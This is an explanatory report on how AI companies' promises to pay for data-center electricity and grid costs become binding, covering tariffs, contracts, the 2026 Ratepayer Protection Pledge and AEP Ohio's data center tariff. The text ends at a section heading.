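# How corporate AI promises become binding: tariffs, contracts and regulated obligations

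## What makes a corporate promise binding

Companies that build artificial intelligence have made two kinds of long-term promise to the public, about electricity and safety. The data centers that train and run AI models use so much power that utilities must build lines and plants to serve them, and the companies have promised to cover the cost so that households do not. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also promised to test those models for severe risks and to act on what they find.

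Some of these promises are now part of contracts, regulated prices, agreements with state officials and statutes that somebody can enforce. Others are pledges, which are public promises that no party has the right to enforce and that carry no set penalty. The difference is easier to see in promises about electricity, because utility regulators have long experience with large customers who changed their minds.

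### Who pays for a power line

An electric utility usually holds a state-granted monopoly over delivering power in its territory. Because its customers cannot go elsewhere, each state has a public utility commission that approves the utility's prices and terms of service. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states and voters elect them in ten, according to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard Law School study of data center power deals. State law requires the commission to approve only "just and reasonable" rates, which means weighing customers' interest in low bills against the utility's interest in profit.

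The main proceeding is the rate case. The utility files its accounts and asks for a total sum, its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is roughly what the utility has invested, less what customers have already paid back through depreciation. The commission then divides the total among classes of customer (residential, commercial, industrial), aiming to charge each class about what it costs to serve. The result is a set of tariffs, which are published terms and charges that apply to every member of a class.

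Suppose a utility builds a $300 million line, spreads the cost over 40 years and earns 8 percent a year on whatever it has not yet recovered. Leaving upkeep aside, customers owe $31.5 million in the first year, made up of $7.5 million of depreciation and $24 million of return. After ten years customers have paid $288 million, but the utility still has $225 million to recover. A data center could therefore pay those bills in full for ten years and then close with three quarters of the line's cost still unrecovered.

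That remainder is a stranded cost, meaning money that a utility spent prudently but can no longer recover from the revenue it expected. According to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), the usual response is to let the utility carry the sum on its books and seek to collect it through future rates, which other customers pay.

Big Rivers Electric Corporation, a cooperative in western Kentucky whose power reaches about 112,000 customers, had long supplied two aluminum smelters. Under contracts signed in 2009, either smelter could leave on one year's notice. Both gave notice, in August 2012 and January 2013, and kept operating on power bought at market prices. Big Rivers lost 850 megawatts of demand and sought higher rates from its remaining customers. In October 2013 the state commission allowed a $54.2 million increase, which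 added about $17 a month to the average bill (WKMS, *Big Rivers Rate Increase Approved*, 2013). In April 2014 it allowed a further increase of $36.2 million a year, or 14.1 percent, about half of what Big Rivers had requested (Kentucky Public Service Commission, *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for a General Adjustment in Rates*, 2014). The Associated Press (2014) reported that the second increase would add about $15 a month per household once reserve funds ran out.

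The Kentucky Attorney General (2014) objected that the remaining customers had never needed or used most of this capacity. A group of industrial customers asked the commission to make Big Rivers' lenders absorb 68.7 percent of the surplus cost. The commission refused because it did not want to undermine the cooperative's finances. Instead, it postponed the depreciation charges on the two plants that customers no longer needed. At the end of 2025, Big Rivers still had $181.4 million on its books for "smelter loss mitigation", including $81.5 million for another station, Green. It expects to clear the balance in about ten more years, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Annual Review* (2026).

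Customers do not always lose this argument. Colton argues in *Excess Capacity* for the "used and useful" test, under which regulators keep surplus plant out of the rate base, so the utility's owners bear the loss. That would have helped little in Kentucky, because the customers' own local cooperatives own Big Rivers.

The smelters broke no promise by leaving, because their contracts allowed it and they had paid their share of the plants' costs for as long as they stayed.

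### One promise in five forms

Take the sentence "we will pay for the grid our data center needs". A company can put it in a press statement, a contract, a tariff, a special contract (an agreement between a utility and one customer that takes effect only if the commission approves it) or a statute. The details vary by state, but the usual consequences are these:

| Form | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | What a breach costs the company | Who can change the words |
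|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Usually nobody | An offer that someone accepted, or a definite promise on which someone reasonably relied | Reputation | The company, at any time |
| Contract | The utility that signed it | The terms, the breach and the loss | Damages, plus any collateral the utility holds | The two signatories |
| Tariff | The utility and the commission, often after an outside complaint | A departure from the published terms | The full charge, plus any penalty in the tariff | The commission, on a utility's filing or by its own order |
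| Special contract | The utility and the commission | Before approval, that the deal meets the state's standard; afterward, a departure from its terms | Damages, collateral and any remedy the commission can order | The signatories, with the commission's consent |
| Statutory duty | Whoever the statute names | A violation of the text | The penalty or order in the statute | The legislature |

### Why a press statement is rarely a contract

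A contract is a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, according to the standard definition in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*. American courts ordinarily give that remedy only if each side has traded something. In a federal opinion reproduced by Open Casebook, a man named Patel claimed that a certification board had agreed to waive its internship requirement for him. He lost the contract claim because he had given the board nothing in return.

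There must also be an offer that somebody can accept. An opinion published by the New York Courts quotes the contracts scholar Farnsworth's remark that no legal system has been "reckless enough to make all promises enforceable", and explains that an offer has to invite the other person to close a bargain by agreeing. Public announcements occasionally meet that standard. In a case that the UNC School of Government uses in its teaching, a North Carolina court treated an advertised prize drawing for a truck as an offer, which people accepted by entering and following the rules. In a press statement about grid costs, the company doesn't ask its neighbors to do anything in exchange, so they have no offer to accept.

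Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without anything in exchange, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. The promise must be clear and definite, the reliance on it must be reasonable, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A Michigan township sued General Motors under this doctrine. In 1988 the company asked for a twelve-year, 50 percent cut in personal property tax on a $75 million investment at its Willow Run plant. The plant manager told a public hearing that, given "favorable market demand", the project would allow the plant to "maintain continuous employment". Three years later General Motors announced that it would move the work to Texas. The trial judge ordered it to keep production at Willow Run.

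The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993). It classed the manager's words as the "hyperbole and puffery" that companies use when they seek a concession. It added that relying on them would have been unreasonable anyway, because several speakers at the hearing had complained that General Motors was committing to nothing, and the township board had approved the tax cut unanimously without attaching a condition. The township could have asked for a written commitment before the vote, when it still had something the company wanted.

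(A false statement may also break consumer deception law, which is a separate route with its own enforcers.)

### Contracts and tariffs

A company might sign a contract with its utility that says, "Customer will pay $2 million a month for fifteen years toward the lines in Schedule A, whether or not it takes power." Lawyers call this a minimum-take contract because the buyer pays for a set amount even if it uses less. The contract gives the utility a definite sum to claim and standing, which is the legal right to bring a claim over a breach. The utility may also hold collateral, which is cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee that the customer provides in advance to cover what it owes if it defaults.

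Households gain much less. They did not sign the deal, so they ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it, and the two signatories can weaken it without asking them. The utility may not enforce it firmly either. If it expects its commission to let it collect a shortfall from other customers, it has less reason to fight a customer it wants to keep.

A tariff removes most of that discretion. Many utilities now have a large-load tariff, a set of published, commission-approved terms for very large customers such as data centers. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Dominion Energy Virginia's GS-5 rate, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires customers of 25 megawatts or more to sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay minimum charges based on the capacity they reserved. Such tariffs typically set a minimum billing demand (a floor on the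 monthly bill) and often charge a fee for leaving early.

A tariff binds a company that takes utility service, even if the company has promised nothing. The South Dakota Legislature's *Tariffs and schedules filed by utilities* gives approved tariffs "the force and effect of law". The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania has likewise held that tariffs bind both the utility and its customer. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *State ex rel. St. Louis County Gas Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1926), a filed schedule of gas rates had the force of law until a new filing or a commission order changed it.

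The tariff binds the utility as well as the customer. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Schedule rate collected*, a utility may not charge anything except its filed rate, and may not refund or waive any part of it. Under the code's *Complaints as to service*, any person or firm can file a complaint that a rate or practice is unjust or unlawful, and the commission can open a case on its own initiative. According to an Alabama opinion on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1998, in a case between AT&T and the reseller Central Office Telephone, that a customer cannot sue on alleged promises that differ from the published tariff, because rates are published to stop a carrier from favoring some customers over others. A data center therefore could not enforce a utility executive's private assurance that the minimum bill will never apply.

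### Special contracts and statutes

A special contract should combine the precision of a contract with the scrutiny of a tariff, but how much scrutiny it gets depends on the commission. In a contested case, outside parties can see the evidence, question witnesses and appeal. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts for data centers and found that few outsiders took part, that commissions readily kept the terms secret, and that many approved the deals in short orders with little analysis. The legal standard can also be weak. Kansas lets regulators approve special rates on grounds such as jobs and tax revenue. Mississippi has removed its regulators' power to review contracts between a utility and a data center, so a special contract there is effectively an ordinary one.

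Duke Energy offered one large customer a new contract with a $325 million discount, and its internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other ratepayers. Those documents became public only because a rival power plant developer sued Duke under antitrust law. Martin and Peskoe concede that a data center could also overpay under a special contract, though they doubt that a utility competing for data centers would try to overcharge one.

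A legislature can write the duty into law, for example "No utility may recover from other customers any cost of facilities built to serve a data center." Enforcing that duty doesn't require proof of a bargain or reliance, and neither the company nor the utility can negotiate it away. Such a law is hard to pass because it is hard for a company to escape. Maryland's House Bill 900, from 2025, was close to such a law in content. It would have required utilities to file tariffs committing data centers above 2.5 megawatts to 20 years of service after an initial build-up period, with collateral equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole term unless the customer had strong credit and ample cash. The bill died in committee, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, and Maryland legislators turned to less prescriptive bills in 2026.

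### Four questions for every commitment

The same four questions apply to a power contract and to a lab's promise about safety testing.

1. Is the duty defined?
2. Can someone enforce it?
3. Does a breach cost more than compliance?
4. Does the duty survive a new chief executive, a new owner or a falling market?

Defining a promise precisely enough to enforce is difficult, even when the promise is about money. In December 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission charges, approved a contract under which a data center pays for its own connection to the network. The utility, AES, plans to recover the cost of upgrading the existing lines from all ratepayers. A company in that position could sincerely say that it was paying for the grid it needed. "We will develop AI safely" is even vaguer, since no particular act would clearly violate it. "We will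 not release a model before an outside auditor has run these tests" names a required step, so a judge could find that the company had skipped it.

Enforcement needs a person or body with both standing and a reason to use it. A utility, for example, may have standing but choose not to enforce a promise because it would rather keep its customer. The third question is whether leaving costs more than staying. If leaving costs $50 million and staying costs $80 million, a company under financial pressure will pay the $50 million, and its lawyers will correctly advise that it may.

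The fourth question is whether a promise lasts after the people who made it have left. A contract binds the corporation whoever runs it, but a press statement lasts only as long as management stays interested. A contract can also survive a change of owner. Century Aluminum bought one of the Kentucky smelters after the seller had given notice to Big Rivers, and had to honor that notice. It also matters which company signed. Facebook's 2016 power contract in New Mexico ran through a subsidiary named Greater Kudu LLC, and a subsidiary's creditors can generally collect from the parent only if the parent has guaranteed the debt. In a falling market, the utility may be able to collect only on that guarantee or from cash it already holds.

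The smelter contracts easily pass the first two questions but fail the last. The smelters would want to leave if the market price of power fell, and they could do so by giving a year's notice.

A commitment can also pass all four and still be a bad deal for the public. After losing the smelters, Big Rivers took on a Nucor steel mill as a customer, under contracts that the Kentucky commission approved in 2020. Some 121,000 other ratepayers now cover about $11 million a year of the mill's fuel costs, and will until 2031, according to The Hendersonian's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. Big Rivers says the mill has strengthened the utility's credit ratings and increased the credits on other customers' bills. State regulators have been examining the arrangement.

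## The Ratepayer Protection Pledge: a promise on power costs with no enforcer

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies publicly promised at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centers need. Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Meta were the first to sign this promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. More than 200 others, most of them electricity suppliers, joined in July. Nobody has the right to sue a signatory that breaks the pledge, and the text sets no penalty.

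### Three earlier promises

US electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, and data centers took much of the blame. Three AI companies made their own promises on power costs before the White House announced its pledge.

Microsoft went first, on January 13, 2026, promising in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) to "pay our way" so that its data centers would not raise local electricity prices. It said it would ask utilities and commissions "to set our rates high enough" to cover the cost of serving it, because a customer cannot choose to pay more than the approved rate. Microsoft also said it would keep paying for the transmission and substation work that its expansion requires.

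OpenAI made its promise the same month, in *Stargate Community* (2026). The main commitment is nearly identical ("paying our own way on energy"), but OpenAI added that it would tailor the commitment to each region. It listed approaches that a local plan "can" include, such as paying for the generation and grid upgrades its load requires, but none is compulsory at any particular site. In most of OpenAI's examples, a partner such as Oracle deals with the utility, so OpenAI may not be the company that signs the power contract.

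Anthropic followed on February 11 with the most exact wording of the three. It promised to pay, through higher monthly charges, for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It also addressed a cost that Microsoft and OpenAI had not offered to cover, the higher prices everyone pays when new demand tightens the power market. Where Anthropic has not brought new generation online, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" that effect. The pledge is weaker for space Anthropic rents in existing data centers, where it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects on prices. A lab that rented most of its computing would therefore owe little under this wording.

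Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reported that a draft White House agreement was circulating by then. Some of these promises may therefore have anticipated the pledge.

### From a speech to more than 200 new signatories

President Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, saying that technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs", according to WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*. At the signing eight days later, he gave a more modest reason, that the companies "need some P.R. help". He had also called the pledge "mandatory", but it is voluntary and companies can leave at any time, according to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*.

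Anthropic was not among the seven companies that signed the pledge in March. On July 23 the president announced an expansion that added 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, by MeriTalk's count. The White House said the signatories account for 80 percent of all power delivered to American homes and businesses. All 23 governors are Republicans. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them (Guillén 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*).

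The utilities' signatures matter more than the governors' because a utility negotiates the rates a data center pays and decides which costs to seek to recover from its other customers.

### The five commitments

The signed text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, has five numbered commitments. Most of them combine firm words with soft ones.

| Commitment | Words that define a duty | Words that weaken it |
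|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Companies "will build, bring, or buy" new generation and pay its "full cost" | They will add capacity for the wider public only "where possible" |
| Power delivery | They will pay for "all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades" that their data centers require | The payment includes "adequate" network upgrade costs, with no definition of adequate |
| Separate rates | They will pay "whether they use the electricity or not" | They will "voluntarily negotiate" the rates in question |
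| Local jobs | They will hire locally and set up training programs | No number of jobs or sum of money |
| Grid resilience | They will coordinate with grid operators | They will offer backup generators "whenever possible" |

The third commitment is the closest the pledge comes to a minimum-take contract. The companies promise to pay "these rates" whether or not they use the power, and a commission could enforce that phrase if it were in a tariff. But "these rates" are the ones the companies will voluntarily negotiate, so if negotiations fail, there is no rate to pay.

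The pledge also sets no duration. A company could pay its full monthly bill for ten years, whether or not it used the power, then close its data center with $225 million still owing on the $300 million line from the previous section, and say it had kept the pledge. Large-load tariffs address this with contract lengths and exit fees, which the pledge lacks. The pledge also doesn't require collateral, so a signatory that went bankrupt would leave its utility with an unsecured claim.

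The second commitment imposes the broadest duty, and it depends entirely on which upgrades a data center "required". This is easy to determine for a substation at the data center's gate, but much harder for a regional line that also serves three towns.

It is also unclear which data centers the pledge covers. Its first commitment concerns companies' "new energy demands". Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Latitude Media, saw room for very different readings. The pledge could require companies to put customers back where they would have been without the data center boom, or it could exempt existing data centers.

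The pledge's most absolute phrase, that companies should pay the full cost "no matter what", appears in the preamble as a description of what the president is calling on them to do. The governors promised the least. In an addendum, they agreed to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", a commitment that would be hard for any governor to break.

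### Why nobody in Washington can enforce it

The president issued a proclamation on the day of the signing, in stronger language than the pledge's. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* uses the language of a contract when it says that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs and have "accepted the terms". But the proclamation has only two operative paragraphs. One declares that the pledge carries out national policy, and the other records that seven companies accepted it. Neither requires any official to check on the companies or provides a remedy against them, and the government promises the companies nothing in return. A president can pressure firms that want federal help, but can also stop at any time.

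The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has no authority to enforce the pledge either, according to Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm. States regulate the retail rates that data centers and households pay. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Inside Climate News that an enforcement clause would have been impractical, because "hundreds of state and local decision makers" control siting, generation and the division of costs.

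FERC's rules may work against the pledge. Ari Peskoe, who co-wrote the Harvard study of data center power deals, argues that utilities are thwarting the second commitment by rolling billions of dollars of transmission upgrades into everyone's rates. They justify this with a 1994 FERC pricing policy, which he says rests on an old model of the industry. FERC has also approved transmission agreements between the Illinois utility ComEd and five data centers. *FERC Undermines Trump's Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, says these agreements leave households exposed to higher rates.

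That leaves the state commissions, which Zenkin says could write the pledge's terms into tariffs or grid connection agreements, though "nothing in the pledge requires them to." To do so, a commission would have to open a case, decide how large a customer must be for the terms to apply, and set the minimum bills, contract length and exit fee that the pledge leaves out. It would also have to find the result just and reasonable on the evidence, since a company's signature on the pledge doesn't settle a state's rates. A commission may hesitate because, as the Kleinman Center notes, a state with strict terms can lose the investment to a state with lenient ones.

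### Nevada: a signatory asks for binding terms

In May 2026 Microsoft asked the Nevada commission to adopt a "Ratepayer Protection Tariff." Utility Dive described the filing as among the most comprehensive attempts so far to keep the cost of AI infrastructure out of general rates. Under the proposal, the utility, NV Energy, would list every substation, power plant and line it needed for a large customer and publicly track each one from planning to operation. The cost of each project would be split into two shares. The customer would pay the Customer Contributed Share, upfront or in installments. The System Benefit Share, which covers whatever the commission agrees is useful to everyone, could go into the rate base.

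Suppose a substation costs $100 million and the commission finds that 30 percent of it benefits the wider system. The data center would then pay $70 million, and all customers would pay off the other $30 million over time. A customer that left early would owe an exit charge for the unpaid part of its own share.

This fills several gaps in the pledge, since it defines the duty, has the commission judge whether it is met and sets a charge for leaving. But the size of the System Benefit Share can be disputed in every case, and the commission could later reclassify assets that a customer had funded. The proposal also departs from take-or-pay terms for the electricity itself, so it is narrower than the pledge's third commitment. The commission planned modeling and a round of public comment before deciding whether to adopt it.

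The tariff has the pledge's name, but Microsoft's January plan probably influenced it more. In that plan, Microsoft had already promised to ask commissions for such rates, and it was supporting a separate rate for very large customers in Wisconsin. The Nevada commission opened the docket in August 2020, after a heat wave strained the state's power supply.

### North Carolina: a utility's signature becomes an argument

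Duke Energy, the largest investor-owned utility in North Carolina, joined the pledge on July 23. That day the state's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, and its governor, Josh Stein, quoted the pledge's text to the company. Jackson asked Duke to make the same promise to the state's utilities commission, "in writing, where it can be enforced", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data* (2026). Stein, a Democrat who did not sign the pledge, called for a legally binding large-load tariff.

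Work on that tariff had begun earlier. Stein created the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force in August 2025, and its *Interim Report* (2026) came out more than two weeks before the companies signed. The Public Staff, which represents customers before the commission, had argued in both of Duke's pending rate cases that existing tariffs did not address the risks of serving data centers, according to S&P Global (2026). Days before joining the pledge, Duke reached a settlement with the Public Staff in one of those cases. For now, the settlement removed three large-load connection projects, worth $173.2 million, from the costs that other customers would pay, WSOC TV reported. It also set a timetable for a large-load tariff. Duke may still seek that amount in a later case, and the Public Staff may contest it.

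On October 8 Duke, several technology companies and customer groups agreed on the tariff's terms. The rules cover projects of 50 megawatts or more, roughly the demand of 40,000 households (WSOC TV, *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates*, 2026). The Public Staff had defined a large load as 25 megawatts, so a 40-megawatt data center would meet its definition but fall outside the agreed rules. The attorney general nonetheless called the tariff a "massive step forward" (Turner, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step forward'*, 2026). Clean energy groups wanted better tracking of costs (Winckler, *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*).

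*NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (Turner, 2026) reports that regulators approved new data center rates in November, in the same decision that raised Duke's rates for other customers. The dates show that the North Carolina tariff did not originate with the pledge. At most, the pledge gave state officials a better argument about the terms, because Duke could not easily oppose a separate rate for data centers after endorsing one in Washington.

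### Indiana: what counts as Google's full share

On October 7 the Indiana commission approved a contract for the utility AES Indiana to serve a Google data center in Monrovia. The utility had announced that Google would pay for all of its energy use and any new infrastructure it required, and that other customers would save over $770 million across 15 years (AES Indiana, *HEA 1007 filing ensures that Google pays for 100 percent of its*, 2026). The commission found that Google should cover at least 100 percent of the incremental cost, meaning the cost that would not exist without Google.

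The savings are less certain than they appeared in the announcement. According to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*, AES Indiana expects Google to contribute more than $770 million toward fixed costs if its demand matches the forecast, but only about $300 million if demand stays at the minimum. Well over half of the advertised benefit therefore depends on how much power Google uses.

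A second dispute is over who will pay for transmission. The companies and regulators say that Google will pay for the whole $737 million project, but a consumer group fears that other customers could have to pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades (Cassel, 2026, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*). AES Indiana says the upgrades Google funds will make the grid more reliable for all of central Indiana. That is a real benefit, but it is also the usual argument for charging all customers.

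An expert quoted in *Are data centers really paying their share* (Paullin, 2026) said such disputes are hard to settle because, while local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, regional upgrades raise questions about who benefits and which jurisdiction should pay. The free-market R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump's AI ratepayer protection* goes further, arguing that a single line can benefit millions of customers, that nobody can calculate each one's exact benefit, and that regulators were therefore right to accept shares "roughly commensurate" with benefit. If so, no company can literally pay for "all" the upgrades it requires, because nobody can say exactly which part of a regional line that is. Peskoe's complaint still holds where data centers are plainly the reason for the upgrade. The Citizens Action Coalition's *AI Data Center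 Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* says Duke is spreading $216 million of upgrades for a Meta data center across all its Indiana customers.

The pledge did not produce the Google contract. AES Indiana structured it under a state law that dates from May 2025, ten months before the pledge was signed. The state commission can also reconsider its own decisions. It allowed AES Indiana a $71 million rate increase in June, then agreed in September to rehear the case. The Citizens Action Coalition had argued that the utility played down the chance of a large data center arriving, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). No signatory to the pledge faces a comparable review of its promises.

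### A press event or a public standard

In July, the White House listed power agreements in seven states as evidence that the pledge was "already delivering real relief" (*President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*). One of them is the Michigan utility DTE's arrangement with Oracle, which OpenAI had already described in January.

Zenkin called the pledge "basically a big press event" unless someone turns it into contracts or tariffs. He added that many utilities already had large-load tariffs with the features the pledge describes. Brian Janous, formerly Microsoft's head of energy, considered such promises meaningless because, he wrote, data centers "have been paying their own way from day one". Peskoe agrees that the pledge does nothing for consumers, but he thinks many data centers are not paying their way. The evidence from transmission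 upgrades supports Peskoe on that point, and if he is right, an enforceable promise to pay in full would be very valuable.

The main evidence that the pledge can serve as a public standard comes from North Carolina, where two officials who had no part in writing it used its words against a utility within hours. Any commission or consumer advocate can do the same when a signatory asks for softer terms. But the standard is loose, and signing the pledge has not stopped companies from opposing stricter rules. In California the industry is fighting a bill to protect customers from price increases caused by data centers, according to a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network quoted by PBS. Florida, whose governor is not among the 23 signatories, enacted a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses.

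A bill in the US House of Representatives would require every state's regulators to consider a ratepayer protection rule but, as Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute points out, would not require them to adopt one. A commission could hold its hearing, reject the rule and still comply with the law.

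## AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Ohio had a binding rule on data center costs almost eight months before any company signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, to write a tariff for data centers. For up to twelve years, companies served under the tariff pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

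### Two rival settlements

AEP Ohio delivers power but, under Ohio law, owns no power plants. Central Ohio imports its electricity over transmission lines, and in March 2023 the utility stopped signing up new data centers there because the lines were nearing their limit. It kept a queue that customers could join without signing anything. When AEP Ohio applied for a new tariff in May 2024, more than 50 customers in the queue wanted a total of about 30,000 megawatts, compared with the utility's 2023 peak load of 9,388 megawatts.

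The tariff case produced two competing settlements, according to the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and an energy group for Ohio manufacturers were among those who signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other (PUCO, 2025).

The technology companies' version would have covered any new customer above 50 megawatts, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that its transmission lines were short of capacity. Customers who chose the shortest contract could leave after year five by paying one year of minimum charges, and those who chose longer contracts could eventually leave without a fee. The utility's version covered only data centers, started at 25 megawatts and charged three years of minimum charges for leaving. The commissioners voted 5–0 to adopt the utility's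 version, with only slight changes to its collateral terms (PUCO, 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the White House pledge 17 months after signing the settlement that proposed the lighter terms.

### The terms for a new data center

The current tariff, Schedule DCT (AEP Ohio, 2026), applies to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, that draw more than 25 megawatts. A developer cannot avoid the tariff by splitting a 60-megawatt project among three subsidiaries on one site, because the utility adds their loads together. The customer must also name a site and either own the land or hold the exclusive right to use it.

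The contract's initial term is eight years plus a load ramp of up to four years, during which a new site grows to its full contracted capacity. Press accounts usually describe a twelve-year contract, but that is the longest initial term, and a customer that needs no ramp signs for eight years. During the ramp, the customer must reserve at least 50 percent of its final capacity in the first year, 65 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fourth. After the initial term, the contract continues until one side gives three years' notice.

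The minimum billing demand reaches the well-known 85 percent of contracted capacity only at sites of about 117 megawatts or more. Smaller sites pay for at least 15 megawatts, plus 85 percent of any capacity between 25 and 75 megawatts, plus all capacity above 75. A customer that contracts for 50 megawatts therefore pays for at least 36.25 (72.5 percent), and one that contracts for 100 pays for at least 82.5. A site that has recently drawn a lot of power can face a higher minimum, because the utility also bills for at least 85 percent of the site's highest demand in the previous 11 months.

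If a customer signs a contract but never opens its data center, the utility still bills it based on its contracted capacity for the whole initial term, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

### The minimum covers wires

Large customers' bills depend on both energy, the total electricity they used in kilowatt-hours, and demand, the highest rate at which they drew power during the month, in kilowatts. The minimum in AEP Ohio's tariff applies to demand, which determines how big the lines and substations must be.

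AEP Ohio uses that floor to calculate the charge for local distribution lines and every rider it bills by demand. A rider is an extra charge that the commission approves separately from the basic rate. The important one here is the Basic Transmission Cost Rider, which pays for the high-voltage network. The schedule lists no distribution demand charge for customers connected directly to that network, so the floor affects their bills almost entirely through the riders.

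Generation, meaning the electricity itself, is a separate purchase. An Ohio data center can buy it from a competing supplier or take the default supply that AEP Ohio arranges, and the tariff's minimum doesn't require it to buy any particular quantity. Insurance Journal's *Ohio Rules That Data Centers Pay for Minimum Energy Needs* (2025) blurred this distinction by reporting that data centers would pay for "at least 85% of the energy they say they need", which would be a much larger obligation.

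Suppose a data center has contracted for 100 megawatts, finished its ramp-up and now draws a steady 40 megawatts. It pays demand-based charges of $8 per kilowatt per month and $50 per megawatt-hour for generation. Both prices are illustrative, and the example leaves out small fixed charges.

| Monthly bill | Without a minimum | With AEP Ohio's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Demand billed | 40 MW | 82.5 MW |
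| Wires, at $8 per kilowatt | $320,000 | $660,000 |
| Generation, 29,200 megawatt-hours at $50 | $1,460,000 | $1,460,000 |
| Total | $1,780,000 | $2,120,000 |

The minimum doubles the wires charge but raises the total bill by only 19 percent. If the customer had to buy 85 percent of its contracted energy, the generation charge alone would be about $3.1 million.

### Leaving costs as much as staying

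Under the tariff, this customer owes the minimum charges throughout the initial term, even if it shuts the site and uses no power. It can end this obligation early only by paying an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, an option that begins five years after the end of the ramp. At $660,000 a month, the fee is $23.76 million.

With a four-year ramp, the company can first use that option at the end of year nine, when the twelve-year contract has three years left. Three more years of minimum charges would also cost $23.76 million, so the exit fee doesn't reduce what the company owes for the initial term. If the company closes the site after year six, it owes the equivalent of six more years of minimum charges, or $47.5 million, whether it pays the exit fee or keeps the contract to the end.

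A company thinking of moving must now pay for the Ohio wires whether or not it leaves, so moving saves money only if the other site is cheaper even after the company pays for wires at both. The company also has a reason to bring work to the Ohio site, because raising its demand there from 40 to 82.5 megawatts would add nothing to the demand-based part of its bill. Under the technology companies' settlement, the exit fee on the shortest contract would have been about $7.6 million, roughly a third as much.

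AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* allows the customer to ask the utility to transfer up to 25 percent of its contracted capacity to another data center on the same tariff. In the example, transferring 25 megawatts would cut the minimum bill by $200,000 a month. The recipient must meet the same collateral rules, the transfer must not leave others with stranded costs, and neither company may pay the other for the capacity beyond the costs of the transfer. The ban on payment stops developers from reserving grid capacity to resell it.

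### Collateral runs out before the contract does

AEP Ohio could collect little of the minimum charges from a bankrupt customer, so it also checks each customer's finances. A customer avoids posting collateral only if S&P rates its credit A- or better, Moody's rates it A3 or better, and it holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral it would otherwise owe. Other customers must post collateral equal to half of their minimum charges for the full term when they sign. The collateral can be cash, a bank letter of credit, or a guarantee from a parent or affiliate that meets the same financial tests.

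In the example, minimum charges over a twelve-year contract total about $86.6 million, including the ramp, so the collateral is $43.3 million. To be exempt, the company would need more than $433 million in cash as well as the required credit ratings. A young AI company without a credit rating would have to provide the collateral or find a sponsor that has a rating.

The collateral requirement falls by one year's minimum charges for every year in which the customer takes service and pays on time. In the example, it reaches zero during year seven. At the end of that year the customer still owes five years of minimum charges, or $39.6 million, with no collateral to cover them. AEP Ohio may reassess the collateral if the customer's finances or ownership change. This gives it some protection against a sale to a weaker owner, but only if it notices the change and acts before the customer is in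 trouble.

If AEP Ohio collects an exit fee or draws on collateral, the settlement requires it to hold the money, with interest, and propose within six months how to return it to its retail customers. Buckeye and AMP, which buy wholesale power for cooperatives and towns, objected that their members also pay for the transmission network and might receive none of the money. AEP Ohio replied that wholesale charges were outside the state commission's jurisdiction.

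### From 30,000 megawatts to 5,642

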